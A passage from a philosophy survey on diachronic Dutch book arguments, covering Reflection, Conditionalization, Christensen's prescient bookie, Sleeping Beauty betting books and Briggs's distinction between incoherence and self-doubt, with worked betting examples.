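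This repair works against any update rule other than Conditionalization. Rescorla also extends Skyrms's theorem in the other direction. If an agent obeys the axioms and conditionalizes on whatever she becomes certain of, no combination of bets is a non-factive book against her. This holds even if she has credences about her own later credences and they violate Reflection.

It may seem odd that such a person could exist. The agent has credence 0.25 in rain on the supposition that her credence tomorrow will be 0.5. If she correctly learns tomorrow that it is 0.5 and conditionalizes on this, she moves to 0.25, which makes what she learned false. So if she can learn only truths about her credence, she cannot both violate Reflection and conditionalize. In that setting, van Fraassen's book is a special case of Lewis's in which the evidence is Q.

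Once errors are possible, she can do both. She becomes certain that her credence is 0.5, conditionalizes, and ends up at 0.25 with a false belief about herself. The bookie shares her certainty and offers her the plain rain ticket for $20. She turns it down because at her actual credence it is worth only $10. Rescorla agrees that this is a strange way to learn, but his theorem also covers the ordinary case of conditionalizing on facts about the weather.

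The theorem protects her less than it may appear to. To show that conditionalizing is compatible with violating Reflection, Rescorla gives a model with two possible states, in each of which the agent becomes certain that she is in the other. We can illustrate this with a patient who has credence 1/4 that she has an infection and is bound to misread her test, so that she will become certain she is infected if she isn't, and certain she isn't if she is. She conditionalizes on what she takes the test to show, but she violates Reflection as badly as possible, because P0(infected | P1(infected) = 1) = 0.

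A bookie who reads her correctly can still take her money. This calculation, again, is not Rescorla's. Today he sells her, for 75 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if she becomes certain that she is infected. If she does become certain, he sells her an infection ticket for $1. If she is healthy, she collects $1 on the first ticket and loses $1 on the second. If she is infected, the first ticket pays nothing and she doesn't want the second, so she loses 75 cents either way.

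The theorem is still correct, because a non-factive book has to cause a loss under every pairing of a state of the world with a belief that she might form. One pairing combines the state in which her first ticket pays with the belief that she is healthy. With that belief she wouldn't buy the second ticket, so she would be 25 cents ahead. This pairing can't occur in the story, because the first ticket pays only if she is certain that she is infected.

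Rescorla defends counting such pairings because an agent may not know today how she will respond to the evidence, and may not know tomorrow what her credence is. This defence works for people who are unsure of themselves, but not for the patient, who is certain that she will misread the test. The theorem shows that violating Reflection does not *by itself* expose a person to a loss under every such pairing, which leaves open whether a bookie who reads her later credence correctly could exploit her.

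The theorem is also limited, as Rescorla points out, to learning in which the agent becomes certain of exactly one claim from a fixed list. He leaves aside people who forget, people who think of new hypotheses, and people whose evidence makes several claims more or less likely without settling any of them.

### Reading credences from what the agent buys

Rescorla assumes throughout that the agent accepts a bet exactly when it is fair or better by her credences, so the bookie can find out what she believes. Zollman and Dorst show how he could do this with a small test bet. The agent here will notice if a fair coin lands heads, but will keep her credence in heads at 0.5 after tails. Today the bookie buys ten $1 heads tickets from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents.

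If she accepts, she must be certain of heads, and the bookie makes no more offers. The coin landed heads, so he collects $9 on the tickets he still holds, and she is down $4.99 overall. If she refuses, the coin landed tails. He then offers her twenty heads tickets, the ten he holds and ten more, for $10 in total. This is a fair price at credence 0.5, so she buys them and loses $5.

The same method would work in the rain example. Tomorrow the bookie offers to sell the agent a $1 rain ticket for 49 cents and to buy one from her for 51. If 0.5 is the only credence in that range she might have, she will accept both offers when her credence is 0.5 and at most one otherwise. The test costs him 2 cents if she accepts both and at most 51 cents if she accepts only one, which still leaves him a profit out of his $2, and he learns what he needs for the $20 sale. So he doesn't need any special insight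 into her mind if she reliably acts on her credences.

But the agent can learn from her own behaviour too. Zollman and Dorst consider two explanations of how she could stay at 0.5 after tails. One is that she doesn't know her own credence. She thinks there is an even chance that the coin landed heads and that she is therefore certain of heads. When she refuses the 99-cent ticket, she can reason that she would have refused it only if the coin had landed tails. She then gives up her remaining credence in heads and refuses the twenty tickets as well. This saves her money, but it means that her violation of Reflection lasts only until her first informative bet.

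The other explanation is that she knows her credence is 0.5 but again considers a possibility she had ruled out. Yesterday she was certain that she would notice if the coin landed heads. Today she thinks it may have landed heads without her noticing. Zollman and Dorst call her unstable. She learns nothing from her refusal, and the bookie takes her $5.

They also consider a bookie who has to decide today which bets to offer on both days, and who must offer them whatever the agent does in between. He can still exploit the unstable agent.

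| | Heads, noticed | Heads, unnoticed | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −$1 | −$100 | +$2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

Today she is certain that she would notice heads, so she ignores the middle column and the first bet looks good to her. Tomorrow, if she has noticed nothing, she gives the middle column credence 0.5, and the second bet looks good too.

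The agent who doesn't know her own credence is safe from this bookie. If the coin lands tails, her later self will have the same credence in heads as she has now, and if it lands heads, her later self will be certain of the truth. So whatever the decision, she expects to do at least as well by leaving it to her later self. Zollman and Dorst call this condition Value, and an agent is safe from all such fixed books exactly when she satisfies it. Value is a self-trust principle that doesn't require today's credence to equal the expected later one, though the two conditions are equivalent for people who always know their own credences.

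Rescorla's repaired version of Lewis's book is also fixed in advance, since the bookie makes the same evening offer whatever happens, but van Fraassen's is not, because the third bet depends on the agent's later credence.

Zollman and Dorst don't decide which of these bookies provides the right test, but they conclude that anyone who wants lasting violations of Reflection to be coherent needs some unreliability in how credences guide actions. Otherwise people could discover their credences by acting on them. With mental noise, for example, a person with credence 0.4 might sometimes bet as though it were 0.5, so neither she nor the bookie could infer her exact credence from an even-odds bet.

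Noise protects too many people from a sure loss. Someone who gives credence 0.75 to heads and 0.75 to tails on the same toss should be easy to exploit, but if her behaviour is noisy she may refuse one of the two tickets, so her loss isn't certain. Zollman and Dorst suggest judging her underlying credences as if the noise were absent, but admit it is hard to say what the bookie may then know about them.

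### Weaker principles that a bookie might enforce

Rescorla thinks a loss is sure only if the agent can see no way of avoiding it. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so someone who bets that Hesperus isn't Phosphorus will lose in every possible world. But if she doesn't know any astronomy, she can imagine winning, so her loss isn't sure in this sense. Similarly, an agent who will in fact know her later credence may still think she could get it wrong. Rescorla therefore rejects the bets as an argument even for Mahtani's Adapted Reflection, which applies only to agents who will in fact know whether they have the credence in question.

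He grants, for the sake of argument, that the bets support a principle he calls Confident Reflection. It applies van Fraassen's equation only to agents who will have perfect access to their later credences and who consider it impossible that this access will fail. He finds the principle "fairly anodyne" because no human being is like that. Anyone who thinks they might misread their later credences satisfies it automatically, whether or not they trust those credences.

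Richard Pettigrew has used non-factive books to argue for two other weakenings, the Weak and Strong General Reflection Principles. According to Rescorla, both restrict how a person's present credences may relate to the credences she might have later, but not how her credence in rain relates to her present opinions about what that credence will be. Neither implies van Fraassen's principle, so Rescorla can accept both.

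A bookie could enforce some restriction of this kind without knowing the agent's exact credences. In an example from Zollman and Dorst, neither party is sure whether the agent's credence in a claim is now 0.4 or 0.5, but both know that it will later be at least 0.6. The bookie can buy a ticket from her today for 50 cents and sell it back later for 60. She accepts both trades whatever her exact credences are, and she loses 10 cents. Her mistake is to hold a credence today that is lower than any she might hold later. In the rain example, by contrast, her credence today may lie between the ones she thinks possible tomorrow, and the bookie needs to know which of them she has reached.

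### Credences that are prices by definition

Some physicists still derive van Fraassen's principle itself from betting. They defend QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which a quantum state records an agent's own degrees of belief about the results of her actions. Fuchs and Schack (2018), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, use the three bets with a side ticket half the usual size. On the rain numbers, their agent would lose $6 if her credence reached 0.5 and $1 if it didn't. Weiss (2026), in *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, leaves out the side ticket. His agent would lose $10 if her credence reached 0.5 and break even otherwise, so her loss is certain only if it does. Skyrms's side ticket, which closed the same gap in Lewis's plan, would make the loss certain here too.

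Fuchs and Schack need Reflection for their physics. Suppose an agent is going to make two successive measurements on a system. They use the averaging condition to work out her present probabilities for the second result from those she would have after each possible first result. The outcome is mathematically the same as the effect of decoherence, which physicists usually describe as a process in which the environment acts on the system. Fuchs and Schack see it as just a matter of keeping one's beliefs consistent.

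Fuchs and Schack take almost the reverse of Rescorla's view of the two rules. They hold that coherence requires Reflection but requires Conditionalization only under further assumptions. They imagine a physicist who measures 4,000 photons and records a zero or a one for each. He began by assuming that the order of the results didn't matter, and about half of them are zeros, so conditionalizing gives him a credence close to 0.5 for the next digit. Then he notices that his results match the first 4,000 binary digits of π. He suspects a practical joke and raises his credence that the next digit will also match to 0.99. They see no incoherence in this, because coherence concerns only a person's beliefs at one time, including beliefs about what he will believe later. The physicist would have had to conditionalize only if he had been certain beforehand how he would respond to such a result.

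The two sides disagree largely over what the bookie is allowed to know. Rescorla lets him know the agent's update rule but denies him a reliable reading of her later credence. Fuchs and Schack assume no rule, but their third bet takes place "if Q is true", and they don't discuss how anyone would find out. This is hardly a gap for them, because they define a probability as the price the agent regards as fair, and a trading partner can read her prices if she quotes them honestly. Similarly, in Zollman and Dorst's first version of the betting game, the agent posts a price for every ticket and the bookie chooses what to buy and sell. The bookie can misread very little when an agent posts her prices like this, or when a market's prices are public. The credal access assumption is much more doubtful for a person who keeps her opinions to herself or isn't sure what they are.

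DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2023), in *Quantum Dynamics Happens Only on Paper*, compare the agent to a futures trader, who has to set a price today for a contract that she will go on buying and selling until it matures. She can't know tomorrow's price, but she can make today's price agree with her expectation of it. If tomorrow's price is one she had never considered, she has done nothing wrong, since Reflection is "really all about t = 0", when she sets her first price. Van Fraassen's own later defences of Reflection didn't depend on bookies. Van Fraassen (1995) set out to argue for it without Dutch books, and in a form that would apply to vague opinions as well as precise ones.

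Neither definition nor timing answers Christensen's complaint that Reflection gives terrible advice. In one of his cases, a man knows that he will get drunk this evening and will then think his chance of causing an accident on the way home is one in a million. His credence now that he will cause one if he drives home drunk is 0.01. Since he is certain that he will be drunk, a bookie can sell him a ticket this afternoon for $100 that pays $10,000 if he causes an accident, then buy it back tonight for one cent. If this guaranteed loss showed that he should follow Reflection, he would have to believe now that drunk driving is safe.

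Fuchs and Schack reply that Reflection detects incoherence but doesn't specify how to remove it. The man can restore coherence by staying sober. If he is going to drink anyway, he can give his car keys to a friend, which leaves his beliefs incoherent but stops him from acting on them. This is sound advice, and it spares him from adopting a ridiculous credence this afternoon. But in giving it, Fuchs and Schack concede most of what Christensen wanted. The man's present credence of 0.01 is reasonable, and the fault lies with the person he will be at midnight. If we still call him incoherent, the word no longer implies that anything is wrong with what he believes now.

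Fuchs and Schack give the same answer to Christensen's comparison with a married couple who share a bank account. A bookie who knows both their credences can make money from the account whenever the husband's credence, conditional on his wife's being q, differs from q. Christensen thought it absurd to conclude that the husband must always agree with his wife. Fuchs and Schack think the couple should still aim for agreement, whether he gives way, she does, or they compromise after talking it over. That is reasonable if they can talk, but the man with the car keys can't talk with his midnight self, and if he could, he would be right not to compromise.

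## Christensen's bookie, who foresees the agent's later credence

The couple with the shared bank account come from Christensen's *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), which attacks every diachronic Dutch book argument, including Lewis's. The paper also introduces a bookie who knows today what the agent's credences will be tomorrow. Neither Lewis's bookie nor van Fraassen's knows this.

### Buying at 40 cents and selling at 70

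Suppose the agent's credence in rain on Sunday is 0.4 today and will be 0.7 tomorrow. The prescient bookie buys a $1 rain ticket from her today for 40 cents and sells her one tomorrow for 70 cents. The two tickets cancel out, so she loses 30 cents whether or not it rains. If her credence were going to fall, he would sell first and buy back later. His profit per ticket is the difference between P0(A) and P1(A), and he only needs to know today which of the two is higher.

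It makes no difference why she changes her mind. If she has credence 0.5 that a coin landed heads and then looks at it, her credence goes to 1 or to 0, and the prescient bookie makes 50 cents either way. She is safe from him only if she obeys a rule that Christensen calls Calcification, which is never to change any credence at all:

P1(A) = P0(A) for every claim A.

If a sure loss to any bookie whatever were a sign of irrationality, these bets would prove that it is irrational to learn anything.

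Van Fraassen's bookie makes the same trades only when the agent is already certain of her later credence, like the man who knew he would get drunk. In that case the bookie foresees nothing that she doesn't. The side ticket costs exactly what it will pay, so it can be ignored, and the bookie makes one trade today and reverses it tomorrow.

### What the profit is evidence of

One could dismiss the prescient bookie under Lewis's rule that a bookie may know no more than the agent, but Christensen gives a different diagnosis. He argues that the 30 cents exposes a mismatch between today's credence and tomorrow's. That would be a fault if the two had to match, but nothing in the bets shows that they do. He doesn't complain that prescience is unrealistic or claim that the book for Reflection depends on it.

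The bookie makes his 30 cents even if he knows no more about the weather than she does. He may have found out only that she will wake up gloomy tomorrow, which is no evidence of rain.

Christensen later set out the conditions under which a Dutch book does reveal a fault, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996). A credence of 2/3 "sanctions" a bet at 2:1 odds, meaning that the agent should, other things being equal, judge the bet fair, even if she hates gambling and would never take it. If someone can work out in advance how to inflict a sure loss at a given set of odds, something is wrong with the odds, and if a *single* set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs too. Alan, with his two tickets on whales, has such a set of beliefs, but the agent who moves from 0.4 to 0.7 doesn't, because one set of beliefs sanctions her first price and another sanctions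 her second.

By using the word "sanctions", Christensen also departs from anyone who defines credences as betting prices, as the QBists do. He considers the suggestion that a belief is partly made up of its typical effects, such as a willingness to pay for certain tickets. By the same reasoning, a strong belief in P would be partly made up of its connection to a strong belief in "P or Q". But the axioms of probability are worth having as a standard only because people can believe P strongly without believing "P or Q" strongly enough. So the connection between belief and price can fail too. Christensen adds that someone with beliefs but no preferences would still be making a mistake if she thought P more likely than "P or Q".

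### A couple with one bank account

Christensen's comparison with a married couple is meant to show that a mismatch between two sets of beliefs proves little. Suppose a husband has credence 0.25 in rain and his wife has credence 0.5. A bookie buys a $1 rain ticket from him for 25 cents and sells one to her for 50 cents. Their joint account loses 25 cents whether or not it rains. Each of them obeys the probability axioms, and they may disagree for good reasons, such as having read different forecasts, so nobody would conclude that one of them must be irrational.

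This simple book corresponds to the prescient bookie's, because the bookie has to know both credences before he starts. Van Fraassen's strategy also has a two-person version, in which the bookie doesn't need to know both in advance. The husband has today's credences from the rain example, except that they concern his wife's credence instead of his own later one. He thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her credence in rain is 0.5, and on that supposition his own is 0.25. The bookie makes the first two bets with him, then finds out her credence. If it is 0.5, he sells her the $40 rain ticket for $20. The sums are the same as before, so the couple end up $2 poorer whatever her credence is.

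If van Fraassen's bets prove Reflection, these bets prove a principle that Christensen calls Solidarity:

P_husband(A | P_wife(A) = r) = r.

A husband who obeyed it would treat his wife as an expert on every subject, and she would have to do the same for him, since the same bets work with the roles reversed. Christensen considers this absurd.

Van Fraassen's bookie can write down his whole plan today and be sure of winning whatever the agent thinks tomorrow. A defender of Reflection might reply that the fault must therefore lie in the agent's current credences. But the plan against the couple also wins whatever the wife thinks, and this doesn't put the fault in the husband.

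The first day's bets are not a Dutch book by themselves. In the rain example, they leave the agent $18 ahead if her later credence is 0.5 and it stays dry. If her later credence is not 0.5, she loses $2 on a side ticket that she bought at a fair price and might have won. If it is 0.5, she loses because of the third bet, which she accepts only because of the credence she has by then. The bookie's plan is sure to win because it covers every case, including the one with a mismatch to exploit, but that doesn't make the mismatch a fault in her first-day credences.

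### The cost to Conditionalization

The same reasoning applies to Lewis's bets. The purchase at 80 cents is acceptable given the gardener's morning credences, and the sale at 60 is acceptable given her evening credences. Christensen accepted that the betting argument for Conditionalization therefore fails along with the one for Reflection. Miller (2022) points out in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* that this was a real sacrifice, because Christensen endorsed Conditionalization itself and these bets were its leading support.

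Skyrms thought Christensen had applied coherence to the wrong thing, by comparing the agent's credences on two days and leaving out her rule for getting from one to the other. The gardener has her rule in the morning, so she is already at fault then.

This is a good answer for the gardener, but only because the rule is her own. Suppose the husband's credence in rain, given a falling barometer, is 0.8, and everyone knows that his wife would respond to a fall by moving to 0.6. Lewis's bookie can sell the husband the morning tickets, buy from the wife in the evening, and take 10 cents from their account in every case. Together the couple have a strategy as definite as the gardener's, but that doesn't make either of them irrational. If the gardener is in a worse position than they are, it is because she now plans to respond to the barometer in a way she now considers wrong. Someone who merely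 predicts that a drug will change her mind has no such plan.

Miller objects to Christensen on different grounds. He agrees that books against one person at two times are like books against two people, but he thinks ordinary synchronic books are like them too. He borrows from computer science the idea of a Byzantine fault, in which a component outputs arbitrary values and the system can't detect it. Two friends who get different totals for a restaurant bill are in this position, because at least one has made a mistake and they can't reliably tell which. (Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that a system with t faulty members needs at least 3t + 1 members to guarantee agreement, so even a third friend wouldn't be enough.) Miller argues that uncorrected faults like this expose people equally to all three kinds of book, which leaves no principled reason to count only the synchronic kind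 against them.

The comparison works for the restaurant bill, where somebody has made a mistake. It works less well for the husband and wife who have read different forecasts, because the bookie can take money from their account until they compare forecasts, though neither has made a mistake. An agent who moves from 0.4 to 0.7 on good evidence can also lose money without having made a mistake, but Alan's two prices conflict whatever his evidence is. So Alan's book does seem to differ from the others.

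Briggs accepts that there are two sets of beliefs but denies that a person's earlier and later beliefs can be as unrelated as those of two strangers. Inference takes time, and someone who believes that if E is true then A is true, and who then learns E, ought to come to believe A. If her earlier beliefs put no constraint on her later ones, she could never finish an argument or make plans. Briggs thinks we should require coherence that is "strong enough to constrain agents, but not strong enough to paralyze them". It should rule out policies of changing one's mind in ways that make no sense given one's present beliefs, but it shouldn't forbid all changes of mind, as Calcification does. Briggs thinks Conditionalization meets both requirements.

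The reply's point about inference is more persuasive than its point about planning. Couples also plan together without obeying Solidarity, but nobody expects a wife to draw a conclusion when only her husband has the premises. Still, this argument doesn't come from the bets, since the prescient bookie profits as easily from an agent who conditionalizes perfectly as from one who has taken LSQ. We need some other reason to think that Conditionalization demands the right amount of coherence before we can say which bookies' winnings count against a person.

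### A bookie who sleeps when she sleeps

Limiting what the bookie may know might do this job, if we could state the limit precisely. Philosophers had to try to state one when they used bets to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first waking. The problem is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake and so has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

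In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock described a book against thirders to show what was wrong with it. On Sunday the bookie sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 on heads. On Monday he sells her a ticket for $20 that pays $30 on tails, which is her price once her credence in tails is 2/3. She loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. But the bookie has to know that it is Monday, which Beauty doesn't know. If he didn't know either, he would sell her the second ticket twice after tails, and she would finish $5 ahead.

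Hitchcock's test for a fair book is that the bookie could go through the experiment with Beauty, sleeping when she sleeps and forgetting what she forgets. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, stresses a refinement that Hitchcock had already made, that the whole process that decides which bets Beauty gets must use only information that she has. If the bookie doesn't know what day it is, but an assistant stops him from making an offer on Tuesdays, the book is as unfair as if he knew. When a book meets this condition, Beauty can never learn anything new from an offer, even if she has heard the bookie's entire plan in advance. The book against thirders fails it, because a thirder who knows the plan will realise when she gets the second offer that it must be Monday. Her credence in tails then drops to 1/2, and she refuses to pay $20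 for a ticket that is now worth $15 to her.

Conitzer doesn't discuss Christensen's prescient bookie, but the test is easy to apply to that case. Suppose the agent knows the bookie's plan. When he offers to buy a rain ticket from her for 40 cents today, she can infer that her credence in rain will be higher tomorrow. If she obeys Reflection, she raises her credence at once and refuses. If she expects a drug to cause tomorrow's credence, his offer gives her no reason to change her price, and she sells. So an agent who knows this bookie's plan can escape him by trusting her later credences, and she doesn't have to keep them fixed.

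Van Fraassen's bookie does better on the test. He offers the third bet only if the agent's credence has reached 0.5, so the offer gives her information only if she doesn't already know her own credence. In that case, the book is unfair for much the same reason that Rescorla found it unreliable.

### Fair books that don't fault the credences

Hitchcock also found a book against halfers that passes his test. On Sunday the bookie sells Beauty, for $15, a ticket that pays $30 on tails. Each time she wakes up, he sells her, for $10, a ticket that pays $20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 on the first bet and gains $10 on the second. If it lands tails, she gains $15 on the first bet but loses $10 at each of her two awakenings. She loses $5 either way, and the bookie doesn't need to know what day it is.

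Whether this proves that the answer is 1/3 depends on how the bets pay and how Beauty makes decisions. Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2004) repaired the book against thirders by changing the terms. The bookie again offers the $20 ticket on tails at every awakening, but if Beauty buys it twice, she pays once and collects once. She then loses $5 in every case, to a bookie who knows no more than she does. However, it is doubtful that a thirder should find this second bet fair. If she expects to accept it at every awakening, accepting it now gains her nothing after tails and costs her $20 after heads.

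Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, defended Hitchcock's book against one published criticism but found other reasons to worry about it. As Conitzer explains, the book fails against a halfer who follows evidential decision theory, on which the best act is the one the agent would be most pleased to learn she had performed. Such a Beauty reasons that if she accepts the $10 ticket on heads now, she also accepts it at any other awakening. Buying it would then gain her $10 after heads and lose her $20 after tails, so she refuses, though her credence in heads is 1/2. A halfer who follows causal decision theory considers only what her present act brings about, and she buys the ticket. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argued, partly from Dutch books, that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists halfers.

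Conitzer's own book avoids the dispute about credences. In his version Beauty wakes up on both days, again without remembering Monday when she wakes on Tuesday, and two coins decide the colour of her room. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. When she wakes up in a white room, either it is Monday and tomorrow's room will be grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's will be black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's was black. Halfers and thirders should agree that each possibility has credence 1/3, so her credence that the second coin landed "opposite" is 2/3. The same holds in a black room.

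On Sunday the bookie sells her a $20 ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes up in a white or black room, he sells her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if the coin landed "opposite".

| | Second coin "grey" | Second coin "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket, bought for $20 | +$22 | −$20 |
| First ticket bought in a white or black room for $24 | −$24 | +$9 |
| Second ticket bought in a white or black room for $24 | no sale | +$9 |
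| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

A causal decision theorist values the $24 ticket at 2/3 × 33 = $22 and refuses it. An evidential decision theorist in a white room reasons that if she accepts here, she would also accept in a black room, since the two situations are exactly alike. That makes her gain after "opposite" $18 instead of $9. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = $4, so she accepts and loses $2 overall.

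The bookie needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can also see, so the book passes Hitchcock's test. Knowing the plan doesn't help her, because if she turns down Sunday's bet she will still buy the later tickets, which as of Sunday have an expected loss of $3. She could escape by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer compares this to seeing Kim be kind to someone on her left and refusing to conclude anything about how she treats people on her right.

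He concludes that the book is a serious blow to evidential decision theory. The book also matters for Christensen's question, because nobody disputes Beauty's credences in this case. Even when a bookie who knows no more than the agent is certain to win, the explanation may lie in how the agent chooses her bets.

Conitzer also describes a version with two people and no memory loss. One Beauty wakes up whenever the original would have been in a white room, and the other whenever she would have been in a black one. They bet from a joint account, cannot communicate, and reason exactly alike. A single bookie dealing with both would know more than either of them, so Conitzer gives each Beauty her own bookie, who sees only what she sees. The account still loses $2. He admits that a loss to a group is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss to one person, since rational people in a Prisoner's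 Dilemma can end up with a result they all dislike. But unlike those people, the two Beauties share a goal, which is to maximize the balance of the same account.

Christensen's couple can have two bookies as well. The first knows the husband's credences and makes the first two bets with him. The second knows the wife's credence and sells her the rain ticket if it is 0.5. As long as the husband and wife know their own credences, neither bookie knows anything that his customer doesn't, and the account still loses $2. So limiting what the bookie knows blocks the argument for Calcification but not the one for Solidarity. Anyone who accepts van Fraassen's bets as a proof of Reflection has to find some other fault with the argument for Solidarity.

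## Briggs's distinction between incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs does not limit what van Fraassen's bookie knows. The bookie still learns the agent's later credence and takes $2 from her on the rain bets whatever happens. Briggs disputes what this loss shows about the agent. Some sure losses come from incoherent beliefs, but others come from an agent's suspicion that her beliefs are, or will become, incoherent. Briggs calls this suspicion self-doubt, and argues that violating Conditionalization is incoherence while violating Reflection is only self-doubt.

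The difference is easiest to see with plain beliefs. If someone believes that it is raining and also believes that it isn't, there is no possible world in which both beliefs are true. If she instead believes *that she has* both of these beliefs, her belief is true in some possible worlds, because people do sometimes contradict themselves. She must still be wrong about something, because either she doesn't have both beliefs or one of them is false.

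Briggs compares this with G. E. Moore's paradox, in which someone believes both that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is raining. She too must be wrong about something, even though it could easily rain without her believing it. Moore pointed out that he could suppose that "what I think true may nevertheless be false". Briggs turns this remark into a test for Dutch books.

### Bets in worlds where nobody would make them

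In the suppositional test, we take the bets that the agent's actual credences sanction, keep their prices fixed, and work out what she would gain or lose from them in every possible world, including worlds where she has different credences and would have turned them down. If she loses in all of them, the bets reveal incoherence. If she loses in every world where her credences sanction the bets, but gains in some of the others, the bets are still a Dutch book but reveal only self-doubt.

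Alan's two whale tickets reveal incoherence. He pays $1.10 for them and gets back $1, and no change in his credences would alter what the tickets pay.

Alan's sister has credence 0.5 in each of the two whale claims. (Briggs has a similar example in symbols.) Her credences are coherent, but she isn't sure what they are. She has credence 0.2 that they are the same as Alan's, and this makes no difference to her opinions about whales. A bookie sells her, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if her credences match her brother's. He also sells her both whale tickets at her own prices, on the condition that they are void unless her credences match his. They don't match, so she loses 2 cents. If they had matched, she would have gained 8 cents on the first ticket but paid $1.10 for whale tickets that pay $1 between them, so she would again have lost 2 cents.

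She therefore faces a Dutch book, but it does not reveal incoherence. The test keeps each whale ticket at 50 cents, the price she actually agrees to pay. In a world where her credences match Alan's, she breaks even on the two tickets and finishes 8 cents ahead overall.

The rain bets give a similar result. Today the agent sells a conditional rain ticket and buys a side ticket. Tomorrow she buys the plain rain ticket only if her credence is 0.5. The table shows what each set of bets would pay in each kind of world.

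| | Credence 0.5 tomorrow, rain | Credence 0.5 tomorrow, dry | Other credence, rain | Other credence, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's two bets only | −$22 | +$18 | −$2 | −$2 |
| All three bets | −$2 | −$2 | +$18 | −$22 |

The agent always ends up in one of the four cells that contain −$2, because her later credence determines which set of bets she makes. The test also includes the other four cells, and she gains $18 in two of them, so Briggs classifies her as self-doubting.

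The agent also gained $18 in Rescorla's objection, but there it was because the bookie misread her. Briggs's argument doesn't require the bookie to make mistakes. Nobody expects the agent to reach the worlds where she gains, and they matter only because they show that the content of her beliefs doesn't guarantee the loss.

By contrast, the gardener's update rule is incoherent by Briggs's test, but only because Briggs adopts Lewis's assumption that the agent can't mistake her evidence. If the barometer has fallen, the gardener makes all her bets against Lewis's bookie and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. The same bets would leave her 50 cents ahead in a world where the barometer hadn't fallen and it stayed dry. The assumption excludes that world. Once she has learned that the barometer has fallen, the test covers only worlds where it has, and she loses 10 cents in all of them.

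The test also solves half of the problem raised by Christensen's married couple. The bets that seemed to prove Solidarity have the same payoffs as the rain bets, so they too produce an $18 gain in some worlds, and the husband counts as merely doubting his wife. But Lewis's bookie can also take 10 cents from a couple who disagree about the barometer, and that loss occurs in every world the test considers. The couple would be incoherent by this test alone, so Briggs needs the separate claim that one person's earlier and later beliefs should fit together in a way that two people's need not.

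### When trust in one's later self is a theorem

If violating Reflection isn't incoherent, it is puzzling that the principle seems so sensible in ordinary cases. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock suggested in 1994 that it is a defeasible norm, which holds in normal conditions but not in others. They described Rational Joe, who obeys Reflection. He avoids obvious blunders and usually gives his evidence the right weight. He knows that he may give it too much or too little weight on a given occasion, but he expects these errors to balance out, and he corrects any that he notices.

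Briggs objects that most of us are less fortunate than Joe, and often notice bad habits of thought that we can't correct. Angels have no mistakes to apologize for, but it would be unwise for the rest of us to adopt their policy of never apologizing. Briggs also finds the proposal incomplete. A person can violate Reflection just by admitting that something might go wrong, even if nothing does, and it is hard to see why she shouldn't admit it. And if the norm sometimes doesn't apply, we need to know what happens to the Dutch book in those cases.

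Other philosophers had proposed exceptions to Reflection. Ned Hall would have us defer to our later selves if we expect to get true evidence and respond to it rationally, and Adam Elga if we trust our future memory and judgment. Briggs's Qualified Reflection gives such exceptions an exact form. Let B1, B2 and so on be the things the agent might learn between now and later, where each is the whole of what she would learn. Then

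P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r,

provided that for every such B,

(i) P0(P1(A | B) = P0(A | B)) = 1, and

(ii) P0(B | P1(B) = 1) = 1.

Clause (i) requires her to be certain that she will conditionalize, at least as far as A is concerned. Clause (ii) requires her to be certain that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her present conditional credences, that exactly one of the Bs is true, and that she can reasonably be certain that conditionalizing is the right way to update.

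The proof uses only the axioms of probability and these assumptions.

1. The agent will have credence r in A exactly when she becomes certain of one of the Bs that would take her there. So P0(A | P1(A) = r) is an average of the values P0(A | P1(B) = 1) for those Bs, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to become certain of each.
2. By clause (ii), she will become certain of B only if B is true. Since exactly one B is true and she will become certain of one, "she becomes certain of B" and "B is true" are equivalent for her. We can therefore replace P0(A | P1(B) = 1) with P0(A | B), and use P0(B) as the weight.
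3. By clause (i), the Bs that would take her to r are the ones for which P0(A | B) is already r.
4. Every value in the average is therefore r, and so is the average.

Suppose the gardener might hear any of several weather forecasts. Two of them, to which she assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, would bring her credence in rain to 0.8. Her present credence in rain, conditional on ending up at 0.8, is (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.8.

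An agent who satisfies the two clauses and the background assumptions must obey Reflection, because otherwise she would violate the axioms. The argument does not involve a bookie, though a bookie could exploit such a violation today.

The qualified principle still has consequences that some people find surprising. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs argues that if she expects the evidence against her hypothesis to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly, then on the supposition that her credence in the hypothesis will fall to 0.01, it should be 0.01 now, before the evidence arrives.

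### Subtracting the expected error

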